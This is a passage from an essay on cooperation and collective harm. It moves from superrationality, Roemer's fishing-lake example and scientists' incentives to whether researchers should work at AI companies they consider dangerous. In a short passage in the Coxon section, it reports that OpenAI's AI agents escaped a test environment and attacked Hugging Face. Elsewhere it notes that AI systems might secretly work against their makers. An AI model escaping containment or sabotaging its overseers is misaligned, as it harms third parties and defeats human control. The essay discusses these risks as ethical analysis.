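3. So either we both cooperate or we both defect.
4. I would rather have $3 than $1, so I should cooperate.

Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. Demski writes in *Superrationality* that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it, but that the idea is to reason as if you controlled the other player's choice as well as your own. Howard notes in an article on the prisoner's dilemma that most of Hofstadter's players seem to have accepted the usual argument that defecting earns more whatever others do, and defected.

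The disagreement is about whether a link between two choices gives a player a reason to cooperate if neither choice causes the other. Two calculators of the same model will give the same answer to the same sum, so anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other, but pressing a key on one does nothing to the other. Hofstadter's critics say that a player who cooperates may learn that the other player has cooperated too, but hasn't caused it. His defenders can reply that players who accept his reasoning will get $3 each, while the critics will get $1 each.

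Even if a link between the players' choices matters, it has to be strong to justify cooperating. Suppose the other player will choose as I do with probability q, whichever choice I make. Cooperating then earns 3q dollars on average, and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so I should cooperate only if q is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For Whiff and Poof, the same calculation gives 10q for pushing and 6q for not pushing, so pushing is better however weak the link is. They want the same thing, so neither can gain by choosing differently from the other.

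A reader's comment in the online discussion *Hofstadter’s Superrationality* compares this kind of cooperation to an unstable equilibrium, which the slightest deviation destroys. This is too pessimistic about a single game, since a player can be 20 per cent unsure that the other player reasons the same way and still cooperate. But if people play many times and copy whoever earns the most, cooperation won't last, because a lone defector among cooperators always earns more than they do.

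### A lake with two fishers

The economist Roemer (2018) reaches a similar result in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, without claiming that one person's choice is evidence about another's. In his theory, each person picks the strategy she would like everyone to use. He calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium, after Immanuel Kant, who thought people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

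One of Roemer's examples is a lake that people fish in common. Suppose Ann and Ben fish there, and each gets a payoff of e(12 − E), where e is the person's own effort and E is their combined effort. The more they fish in total, the less each unit of effort brings in.

- **If each responds to the other:** When Ben's effort is 4, Ann gets e(8 − e), which is highest when her effort is also 4. The same is true for Ben, so neither wants to change. Each gets 4 × 4 = 16.
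- **If each asks what both should do:** When both make the same effort, each gets e(12 − 2e), which is highest when e is 3. Each gets 3 × 6 = 18.

If Ben keeps to 3, though, Ann can do better by increasing her effort to 4.5:

| | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both make an effort of 4** | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Both make an effort of 3** | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| **Ann 4.5, Ben 3** | 20.25 | 13.5 | 33.75 |

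Roemer proves that whenever each person's effort always hurts the others, as in fishing, or always helps them, as in paying for a public good, no alternative to a simple Kantian equilibrium would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. To prove this for the lake, suppose some other pair of efforts would be better for Ann or Ben and no worse for the other. If the one who fishes more in that pair cut back to the other's level, the one who fishes less would do better still. That person would then prefer this shared level to 3, which is impossible because 3 is the shared level they both like best.

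Nobody in this example has to care about anyone else. Economists often explain cooperation by adding something to people's preferences, such as a dislike of unfairness or a warm glow from helping. Roemer thinks this gets the explanation backwards. He enjoys a warm glow when his daughter understands the quadratic formula, but he didn't teach it to her to get the glow. *How We Cooperate* (2019) leaves people's preferences as they are and changes the question they ask when deciding what to do.

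Caring about each other would also solve Ann and Ben's problem on the lake, though it doesn't help Whiff and Poof. If Ann and Ben both wanted the highest total, each would keep adjusting until their efforts added up to 6.

### When others don't do their part

All of these plans assume that other people will play their parts, and often they won't. Doing one's part alone can then be harmful, useless, or useful but at a loss to oneself. If Whiff pushes while Poof is asleep, he turns an outcome worth 6 into one worth 0. As Parfit says of theories that require this, it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do. If two of the boat owners use toxic paint, the third spends an extra €100 and the lake dies anyway. If Ben makes an effort of 3 while Ann takes advantage of him, he ends up with 13.5 instead of 16, but together they still get more than if both made an effort of 4.

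Rule consequentialists can add an exception, changing the rule from "push" to "push, unless the other person won't". Whiff then doesn't have to push while Poof is asleep, which would produce 0. But if both men are awake and neither pushes, both have obeyed the new rule and the result is still only 6. Regan thought that most attempts to make such theories sensitive to what others do have this problem.

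The economist Roy Harrod, whom Regan credits with anticipating his theory, suggested a more useful qualification, that when most people don't follow a good practice, a person should ask whether it would still be worthwhile if only the conscientious followed it. A survey of such duties by Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, includes the philosopher Sean Aas's version, which requires people to be prepared to do their part if they are sufficiently certain that others will too. Neither Whiff nor Poof would meet that requirement if he left his button alone out of indifference.

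People who are willing to do their part may still fail to act if each waits for the others. Roemer describes "conditional Kantians", who will recycle or go on strike once a certain share of the others do. Suppose a factory has a hundred workers, and five of them will cross the picket line unless someone stops them. Ten will strike only if at least 96 people do, ten more if at least 90 do, thirty if at least 80 do, and forty-five if at least 50 do. If the five are kept from crossing, all hundred strike. If they cross, only 95 are left, which is too few for the first ten, who go back to work. That leaves 85, which is too few for the next ten, and the strike shrinks to 75, then 45, then nobody. Roemer thinks this is why a strike may need punishments that apply to only a few people, even though most of the strikers aren't acting out of fear.

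Those who rely on superrationality deal differently with people who won't cooperate, by leaving them out of the plan. If the reluctant torturer has good reason to believe that 199 colleagues are reasoning just as she is, she can treat her choice as settling two hundred button presses instead of one. She leaves out the eight hundred who never think about it, because her decision is no evidence of what they will do. This avoids useless sacrifices if she is right about the two hundred. But people easily overestimate how many others think as they do, and colleagues who share her feelings may still reason differently about what to do.

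Conditional cooperation seems the most defensible of these replies, because it doesn't depend on whether linked choices count and doesn't require anyone to push a button alone. Its weakness is that it relies on information people may not have. In the same collection, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that appeals to a cooperative attitude tend to replace the original case with one in which people can influence one another, which Whiff and Poof cannot do. But most people in real local optima can at least talk to each other, and if Whiff could call across to Poof, it would be hard to excuse him for not doing so.

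Roemer doesn't think it is rational to ask what everyone should do in a game that people really play only once. He thinks it makes sense when people are in the same position and have learned to trust each other. Those conditions are much easier to meet in a fishing village than among everyone who drives a car.

### Scientists and their incentives

People who could do better together often blame their incentives. The neuroscientist Yarkoni (2018), in *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, complains that his colleagues use incentives to excuse poor research. Some run one analysis after another until something looks significant (p-hacking). Others leave out the studies that didn't work. They agree that science would be better if nobody did these things, but say they need publications to get jobs.

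Yarkoni gives nine reasons to reject the excuse. One is that it excuses too much. The psychologist Diederik Stapel, who made up the data in more than fifty publications, also blamed the pressure to publish. His colleagues didn't accept this, and since they faced similar pressure without inventing data, Yarkoni concludes that they can resist incentives when they want to. He also points out that cutting corners harms careful researchers, who lose jobs to those who do it.

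Yarkoni also thinks the career benefits of cutting corners are smaller than people assume. It might raise a graduate student's chance of a permanent post from 7 to 11 per cent, but she would probably leave academia either way. Some researchers promise to do better once they are established. Yarkoni recalls at least half a dozen who told him this, and as far as he knows, none of them meaningfully did better.

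A careful scientist among careless ones is more like Ben on the lake than like Whiff. Her care may leave her worse off, but it still makes her papers more reliable, which benefits whoever uses them. Because doing her part is useful even if others don't do theirs, "everyone does it" is a weaker excuse for her than for someone whose lone effort would make things worse.

But careful scientists may not stay in science. One of Yarkoni's readers objects that bad incentives can select people who are more willing to compromise, without corrupting anyone. By Yarkoni's own figures, if half of a thousand applicants cut corners, 55 of the corner-cutters get permanent posts and 35 of the careful applicants do. So more than 60 per cent of the scientists who train the next generation cut corners.

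A reviewer in *Tal Yarkoni*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Yarkoni demands data from others and gives almost none himself. The reviewer thinks that for people who do become professors, following the incentives might have raised their chances of doing so from 20 to 80 per cent. Like Sinnott-Armstrong, the reviewer doesn't accept that an act is wrong because it would be disastrous if everyone did it. The reviewer also thinks that if everyone in a town smokes cannabis despite a ban that nobody enforces, it is wrong to accuse each smoker of defecting, even if they could get the law repealed by all stopping. This comparison is less persuasive, because the smokers only miss a chance to change a law, whereas a misleading paper can waste years of someone else's work.

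The reviewer's best point is that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all, so people should conform to most of them and resist in only a few areas. This is a problem for any view on which we must play our part in the best plan, because there is a best plan for research, another for clothing, another for the climate, and so on. Someone who did her full part in all of them while most people did nothing would have little time or money left. Another participant agrees but makes an exception for institutions whose purpose is to find the truth and for those that handle highly dangerous technologies, because giving in to bad incentives does more damage there.

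Several of Yarkoni's readers doubt that telling people to behave better will change a whole profession. One accepts that incentives are no excuse but says that large groups improve only when their circumstances change. Yarkoni's replies are milder than his essay. He says that scientists who give in to the incentives should take some of the responsibility, as a driver who gets a speeding ticket should, but not that they must never give in. This view is compatible with changing the incentives.

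Scientists are also in an unusually good position to change them, because they review one another's papers and sit on the committees that award grants and jobs. Suppose five professors are choosing a new colleague. All five would prefer the most careful applicant, but each expects the other four to vote for the one with the most publications, and doesn't want to split the vote and let in someone worse. So all five vote for the applicant with the most publications. Any one of them could probably have prevented this by asking the others before the vote whom they preferred.

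## The case for working at an AI company one thinks dangerous

AI researchers also blame competition, and some of them think they may be contributing to human extinction. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than any human. These researchers worry that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the right aims.

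In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with part of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

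*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the views of Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams and stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Marks said the more senior employees are, the more they worry. He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and can only nudge them towards better behaviour.

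The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But anyone who believes a figure like that needs a reason to keep working at an AI company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) had offered one ten months earlier, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at a grant-making foundation, much of it studying the risks of AI, and was about to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

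### Luck, or help from AI

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody else.

He also doesn't think any company has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find, and it rested on two hopes. The first was that people would get lucky and find they could align superintelligence without making big scientific advances very quickly. The second was that, if they did need those advances, less capable AI systems could make them. But such systems might be faulty or secretly work against their makers, and their work would become harder and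 harder to check. Researchers also couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. Writing out the plan made him more pessimistic.

He doesn't think new medicines and economic growth justify the risk. The only justification he finds viable for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. This is the replaceability argument applied to companies instead of workers. He would prefer enforceable limits that stop anyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely. In a wiser world, he says, Anthropic wouldn't be allowed to continue. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own in the actual world, much less that nobody who cares about safety should work there.

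### From the company to the employee

Carlsmith considers an objection that runs roughly like this:

1. Anthropic does more harm than good.
2. Nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good.
3. So nobody should work for Anthropic.

He doubts the first premise. A company that builds the most capable models can do some things better than outsiders can, such as testing safety methods on those models, publishing the results, showing the public how models misbehave and supporting sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by helping to speed up the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that he is less sure than he would like to be, and that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which is the same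 complication Todd raised about the replacement's old job.

He partly concedes a weakness in this argument. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would badly damage the business, but his list of good actions includes supporting pauses and switching to safety research at the right moment, which could be very expensive for the company. Publishing research costs much less, so the argument is more secure if it rests mainly on that.

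He also rejects the second premise, so his decision doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He knows people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He has a similar intuition about safety researchers at Anthropic, and names Hubinger as an example.

### Three questions in a footnote

In a footnote, Carlsmith separates three questions about someone who works for a harmful organisation, one of which is the consequentialist question of whether her working there makes the world better. To a first approximation, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so if that is harmful, she should expect to do harm. But her own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm.

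Suppose a company adds 100 units of risk a year and a new safety researcher makes it 0.1 per cent more effective, perhaps by making its products more reliable. That adds 0.1 units. If she estimates that her research will remove 0.3 units, she should expect total risk to fall by 0.2. If it removes only a quarter of that, 0.075 units, total risk rises by 0.025. If she could have removed 0.25 units at a non-profit without helping the company, she should have gone there even if her estimate was correct. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty about his own move concerns what he could have done elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain how he weighed it.

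The deontological question is whether taking the job is permissible even if the results are good. Kutz would ask whether the safety researcher intends to do her part in building dangerous AI. The test of the torturer's sticking button may help answer this. If a training run for a more powerful model fails and she hurries to fix it, she looks like a participant. If she only studies the models that others build, and would be relieved to see the run fail, it is harder to call her one. She also differs from George the chemist, whose job would be to do the harmful research. Lepora and Goodin could still call her complicit if she knowingly makes the company stronger, but on their view taking the job may be the best choice open to her.

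The decision-theoretic question is about other people who reason as she does. If their choices are linked to hers, perhaps she should pick the policy she would want all of them to follow, as Hofstadter wanted his friends to do. Carlsmith discusses this mainly in relation to the companies. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, one might argue, Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act. He replies that some competitors, like a tenth chemist who doesn't care whether cigarettes are addictive, seem set on going ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's in the right way.

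That reply doesn't cover his own choice. His decision is most likely to be linked to those of other safety-minded researchers with offers from AI companies, many of whom do care what the others do. He would need to show that it is good for all of them to follow his policy. If they accepted every safety job a company offered them, there might be hardly any experts left outside. The effects would be milder if they accepted only jobs that suited their skills unusually well, as he believes this one suits his.

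He reports a reasonably strong intuition that at least some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly on all three counts, but he doesn't try to settle the deontological and decision-theoretic questions. If he is right about even one of these people, the second premise is false as stated, and the objector has to say what makes a particular job wrong. But the intuition is about colleagues and acquaintances he evidently admires, and it gives someone who thinks they are all making a mistake little reason to change her mind.

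### What the job does to the field

Carlsmith also considers several objections that would apply even if his work were useful. One is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and one bad decision there could affect most of the field.

Hubinger, posting as evhub, heard the same complaint when he asked in *evhub's Shortform* what Anthropic should do differently. One commenter worried that the company was damaging the field simply by hiring so much of it, but didn't think anyone was acting unethically by going to work there. This is a collective harm, since no single hire makes the field noticeably less independent. Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to it, but argues that the particular job is notably better for him at Anthropic than elsewhere, and that working near others who share his concerns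 has some benefits.

Another objection is that people who want to restrain AI companies should work from outside them, because the companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith agrees that it is extremely important, but he doesn't think it should be the only priority, since much of the point of slowing down is to gain time for safety research. He adds that insiders can help with restraint too, for example by getting a company to share credible evidence of danger.

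His joining might also lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. He admits that joining signals some approval, because he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. But he lists his disagreements. He is more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the typical Anthropic employee is, and he might push harder for regulation. He also thinks it was bad that Anthropic once had secret agreements that stopped people from criticising it. Readers of the essay will know his position, but many more people will hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk has gone to work there.

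### What the job does to the person

An employee may stop saying what she thinks. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that it would need to approve only what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he will keep its communications staff informally updated. He still expects some pressure against speaking freely, because colleagues may disapprove, he will know confidential things, and he will be busy.

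Her views may also change. Carlsmith had published many of his main views before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who hold different ones. He won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. That is reasonable, but he may not be able to tell whether arguments or the people around him changed his mind. Other people can at least compare his later views with his earlier writing and ask him about any change.

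AI companies pay partly in equity, so staff can lose a great deal of money if the company puts safety before growth. Nolan reports that, by September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Carlsmith says he will try to live in a way that leaves him comfortable with resigning and with the shares losing their value, but he recognises that some risk of bias remains. When a reader asked why he would take equity at all, he said he cared about what he could donate and also about his own security and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the equity for the time being and keep the question open.

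If his job at Anthropic stops him from doing roughly the public writing he wants to do, Carlsmith will treat that as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He thinks he would most likely leave because he could do better work somewhere else. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

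These conditions depend heavily on his own judgement, which his colleagues and equity might distort. One reader asked him when it would be right for Anthropic to drop out. If he had written down an answer before he started, it would have been more useful than a general willingness to leave, because other people could have held him to it.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some readers thought Carlsmith had argued himself into a job he knew he shouldn't take. One commented that his essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". This commenter found his replies much weaker than the objections and thought that, deep down, he knew the job was unconscionable. The commenter also said Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative of opposing the companies by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker.

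Another reader answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about how strong the objections and replies were. The critic's comment drew 16 votes of disagreement and only 3 of agreement, which puzzled the critic because more readers had also disagreed with the essay than agreed with it. Someone pointed out that a person can think Carlsmith made the wrong choice without thinking he deceived himself.

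The accusation is hard to test, because a sincere person who found the decision difficult would also write a long essay full of objections. But it gives readers a reason to check most carefully the steps that rest on his impressions, such as his feeling that the industry would be worse without Anthropic. The complaint about alternatives is partly unfair, since he does discuss working for restraint from outside. However, he discusses it as a question for the whole field and says almost nothing about why he shouldn't do it himself, so the critic has no argument to assess on that point.

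### Making AI safer and making it stronger

Carlsmith's defence applies much better to some jobs than to others. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance, and security, such as protecting models from theft. It says these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. But the "vast majority" of jobs, from designing more powerful models to marketing and human resources, mainly help the company grow and speed up AI progress. It advises avoiding those unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed.

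80,000 Hours' overall verdict is "it's complicated", and it has become more cautious. The original version of its article, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, while the current version says "some roles". 80,000 Hours explained that events in the year after the first version had made it more concerned. It describes how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but he returned and replaced the board. Several senior safety staff later left, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved their team.

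The organisation has also moved further away from the replaceability argument, which holds that someone else would do the job anyway. The guidance treats this as a weak excuse for harmful work, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so one more worker probably means more work gets done. It advises people who do join to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

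In a more recent page, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people already at these companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It mentions OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. It also praises people who left, including a former head of governance who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

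In an online discussion, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one critic argues that this advice gave ethically motivated people a "green light" to join companies when they might otherwise have accepted lower pay at universities. The critic thinks this weakened academics' ability to criticise the companies and advise governments. 80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to Anthropic. Its largest funder is the foundation Carlsmith left, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

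The line between the two kinds of job isn't sharp. Alignment researchers helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. Carlsmith's own job is also a mixed case. He acknowledges an argument that better instructions won't help much because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He replies that a model could also do terrible things while following badly written instructions, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well researchers can get models to obey them.

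There are arguments for jobs that make models more capable, too. An unusually responsible company might keep less careful ones from taking the lead, or someone might take such a job to gain experience for safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that the harm would be tiny, because one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the roughly 6,000 authors who attended a leading AI conference in 2021. But suppose AI research gives eight billion people a 10 per cent chance of dying. The expected toll is 800 million deaths, and a six-thousandth of that is about 133,000. One more researcher may add much less than this average, but even a hundredth of it would be more than a thousand deaths. The adviser therefore has to rely on the good that the researcher does later, and 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical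 acts.

The same arithmetic supports the case for safety researchers joining AI companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher at an AI company is unlikely to improve humanity's odds substantially. But someone who lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected eight thousand lives, so a small effect isn't a good enough reason to stay away. Its other warning, that a company might legally prevent a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere, is more serious.

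So Carlsmith's argument can justify a safety job at a harmful company if the person's own work removes more risk than it adds and she has no better option. It can't justify a job making models more capable there, unless she expects to do some good that outweighs the harm. That job might do more harm than good even if the company as a whole does not, because the company's benefits could come from its safety research while each extra engineer speeds up the race. Some people who have done safety work inside now prefer to do it outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. The reason given is that competition pushes every AI company to underinvest in safety.

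## The case for refusing or leaving such work

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after only four months there. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model gets most of its general ability by learning from huge amounts of text. He did not do safety research, and Carlsmith's argument is weakest as a justification for jobs like his.

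He explained himself in seven posts on the social network X. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprints them in full. The reasoning is roughly:

1. The people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
2. Many at OpenAI haven't taken in what that means. People at Anthropic have, but they keep building because they think nobody else would do it responsibly.
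3. Joining this race is a gamble that no private company should take. Anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.
4. There may well be a better way, because recent accidents have made American companies more likely to agree on a slower pace.
5. So researchers should call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

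The accident he mentions is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment.

Coxon accepts that it is happening but denies that this settles what a researcher should do. His reason resembles the case of the ten chemists, each of whom took the job only because they expected the others to. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) recalls how the companies began. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI, and each new company gave the others another rival to fear.

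But there may be a tenth chemist who doesn't care. Coxon doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race, and says that preventing one may take a temporary ban on making models more capable. If some company or country would go ahead whatever the others did, then mutual fear explains only part of the race.

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. The blogger goes too far in concluding that the disagreement was never about the facts. How likely the companies are to reach an agreement is a question of fact, and someone who thinks it unlikely has more reason to stay in the race.

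### What Coxon gave up and what he left out

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still has equity in OpenAI. People often suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertising, and he could answer that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

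Several journalists complained that the former Anthropic researcher had disclosed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini (2026) objects in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he shared no emails, named no project that could be shut down and proposed no legislation. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said the researcher wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

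Krietzberg is right about that. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. But his main charge is about what both companies are openly trying to do, which he can make without leaked documents. Forlini is also a little unfair about the lack of proposals, since the posts mention an agreement on pace and a temporary ban, though they don't explain how either would work. Forlini does see one advantage in the vagueness, since other uneasy researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects proof.

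The posts mix several claims that need different evidence. One is that the work does more harm than good, and another is that nobody may impose such a risk on other people without asking them. Critics of the companies also say that employees should look harder at what their employer does, which someone could accept while rejecting the other two claims.

### Safety research that speeds things up

Some critics claim that even safety researchers at AI companies do more harm than good. This is more surprising than the claim that people who make models more powerful might do harm.

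Part of the argument is that safety research speeds up development, as training models on people's ratings arguably did. Some plans for supervising very capable models depend on AI supervisors, so someone first has to build AI about as good as human researchers. Even a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to improve.

Carlsmith admits that joining a company signals some approval of it, and critics think this helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and persuade legislators to hold off on legislation. People who work there also aren't helping governments or independent groups prepare for a halt, which some critics consider the most urgent and neglected work.

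Suppose a company's safety team lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent, but also makes the models useful enough to bring superintelligence forward by a month. If each month of preparation would have lowered the chance by half a percentage point, losing a month raises it to 19.5 per cent, and the team has still done some good. But if legislators also drop a law because of the company's reputation for safety, and that law would have allowed two more months of preparation, the chance rises to 20.5 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities, so both sides are relying on judgement.

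Defenders of safety jobs argue that if worried people stopped taking them, the companies would presumably go on building models, and less able or less worried people would study the dangers. Refusing a pretraining job at least keeps a researcher from contributing to what she fears, but refusing a safety job keeps her from helping to prevent it.

This is a good reply, but being replaceable reduces the good the safety researcher does as well as the harm. Her contribution is then mostly the difference between her and the next candidate, such as how much better her research would be and whether she would object when the other person would keep quiet.

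Her influence on colleagues could also help or do harm. One defender of safety jobs bets that engineers take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about it. But a machine-learning expert who decided about ten years ago not to work on making models more capable has wondered whether just asking good questions over lunch at OpenAI would have sped the company up by 2 per cent.

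The argument is most convincing for safety jobs whose results go straight into products. It is much less convincing for published research that doesn't make the company's models more useful, because any harm would have to come from helping the company's reputation and from keeping the researcher from work they could have done elsewhere.

### A taxi at a rising bridge

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks if he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. They say no, of course. But at least the driver asked. In August 2025 Sam Altman was about to release GPT-5, and Häggström points out that he had asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. (GPT-5 didn't kill anyone's family, but a driver who clears the gap has still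 taken the risk.)

Some people would accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough benefit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at 2 per cent, since AI might also save people from other disasters. Häggström doesn't name his limit, but he thinks the actual risk is far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

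So far this is an argument about how much risk is too much, and a company could answer it by showing that the total risk would be higher without its work. That answer doesn't work against the argument from consent, which is that a company may not risk the lives of people who haven't agreed, even if its rivals would risk them more recklessly.

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin doubts that the public would be pacified by hearing that Anthropic added relatively little danger because other companies were already endangering everyone. At least one outsider reacted as Samin would expect. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from people such as Hubinger more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

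In the discussion under Samin's posts, a critic of the companies says that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you must not join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender answers that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critic replies that the surgeon needs the patient's permission.

Another participant offers a stranger case in which three hitmen are after you, so I hire a fourth with terrible aim, hoping he reaches you first and his shooting scares the others away. My plan may be stupid, but I'm not trying to kill you. Someone else likes the comparison and adds that I get infinite gold if you survive. I also should have called the police.

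For an AI company, the equivalent of calling the police would be asking governments to stop the whole industry, including itself. The critic who brought up Bob thinks a company that did this loudly, and lobbied hard for it, might be in a moral grey area rather than plainly in the wrong. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, which is a step in this direction but much less than a shutdown.

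Häggström acknowledges a difficulty with requiring consent. If each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affected everyone, but without one, some people would bear a risk they never accepted. He therefore asks for collective consent, which would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This is more practical than individual consent, but even an American election that met those conditions would leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk.

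The best reply to the argument from consent is that consent matters less when people face the danger anyway. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without her permission if she would otherwise die. One defender says that if a company could end the risk by stopping, it would be highly reckless to continue, but that no company can. On this view, each company should do whatever lowers the risk most.

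That reply would justify a company that lowered the total risk and had no way of asking people first. But the public can be asked, unlike an unconscious patient, and the patient's illness isn't caused by surgeons who each operate because the others would. When the danger comes largely from the companies themselves, they can't all treat it as something that was going to happen anyway.

Even if the argument works against companies, it doesn't apply equally to everyone they employ. A pretraining researcher helps create the risk, but a safety researcher may not, unless her work makes the models more powerful or helps keep the company in business. The critic compares safety researchers to officials in a genocidal party who only did paperwork in another department. But paperwork helps a party function, whereas a researcher who publishes evidence that a model is dangerous may make it harder for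 her company to go ahead.

### Finding out what the company does

Samin also tells Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and think for themselves. Samin accuses the company of lobbying against regulation, including rules that would have made safety policies like its own compulsory, and says its representatives aren't honest with governments about the danger.

This argument implies that anyone whose work might contribute to an enormous harm has to find out whether it does, not that working at Anthropic is wrong. Lepora and Goodin would agree, because they hold that people can be to blame for contributions they should have known about. Employees can't meet this duty just by trusting their leaders, because they need to check those leaders' decisions.

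A dispute over a bill in New York shows what checking might involve. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the bill appeared to allow fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run. An employee could read both statements and the bill in an evening. She might decide Clark was wrong about small companies but right that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting safety incidents.

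The duty to check remains, but it is limited because nobody can check everything. An expert on the inner workings of models may be a poor judge of legislation, and she can't find out what lobbyists say in private meetings. Every large organisation depends on people trusting colleagues who know more than they do. She can still read what her company says in public, ask the people who write it to defend it, and talk to someone outside the company who disagrees. She should check Samin's accusations in the same way before she acts on them.

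If she finds that the company has misled her, she has a reason to leave that doesn't depend on the chance of extinction. If she finds that it has been honest, she has met the due diligence objection to staying.

### Advertising and surveillance

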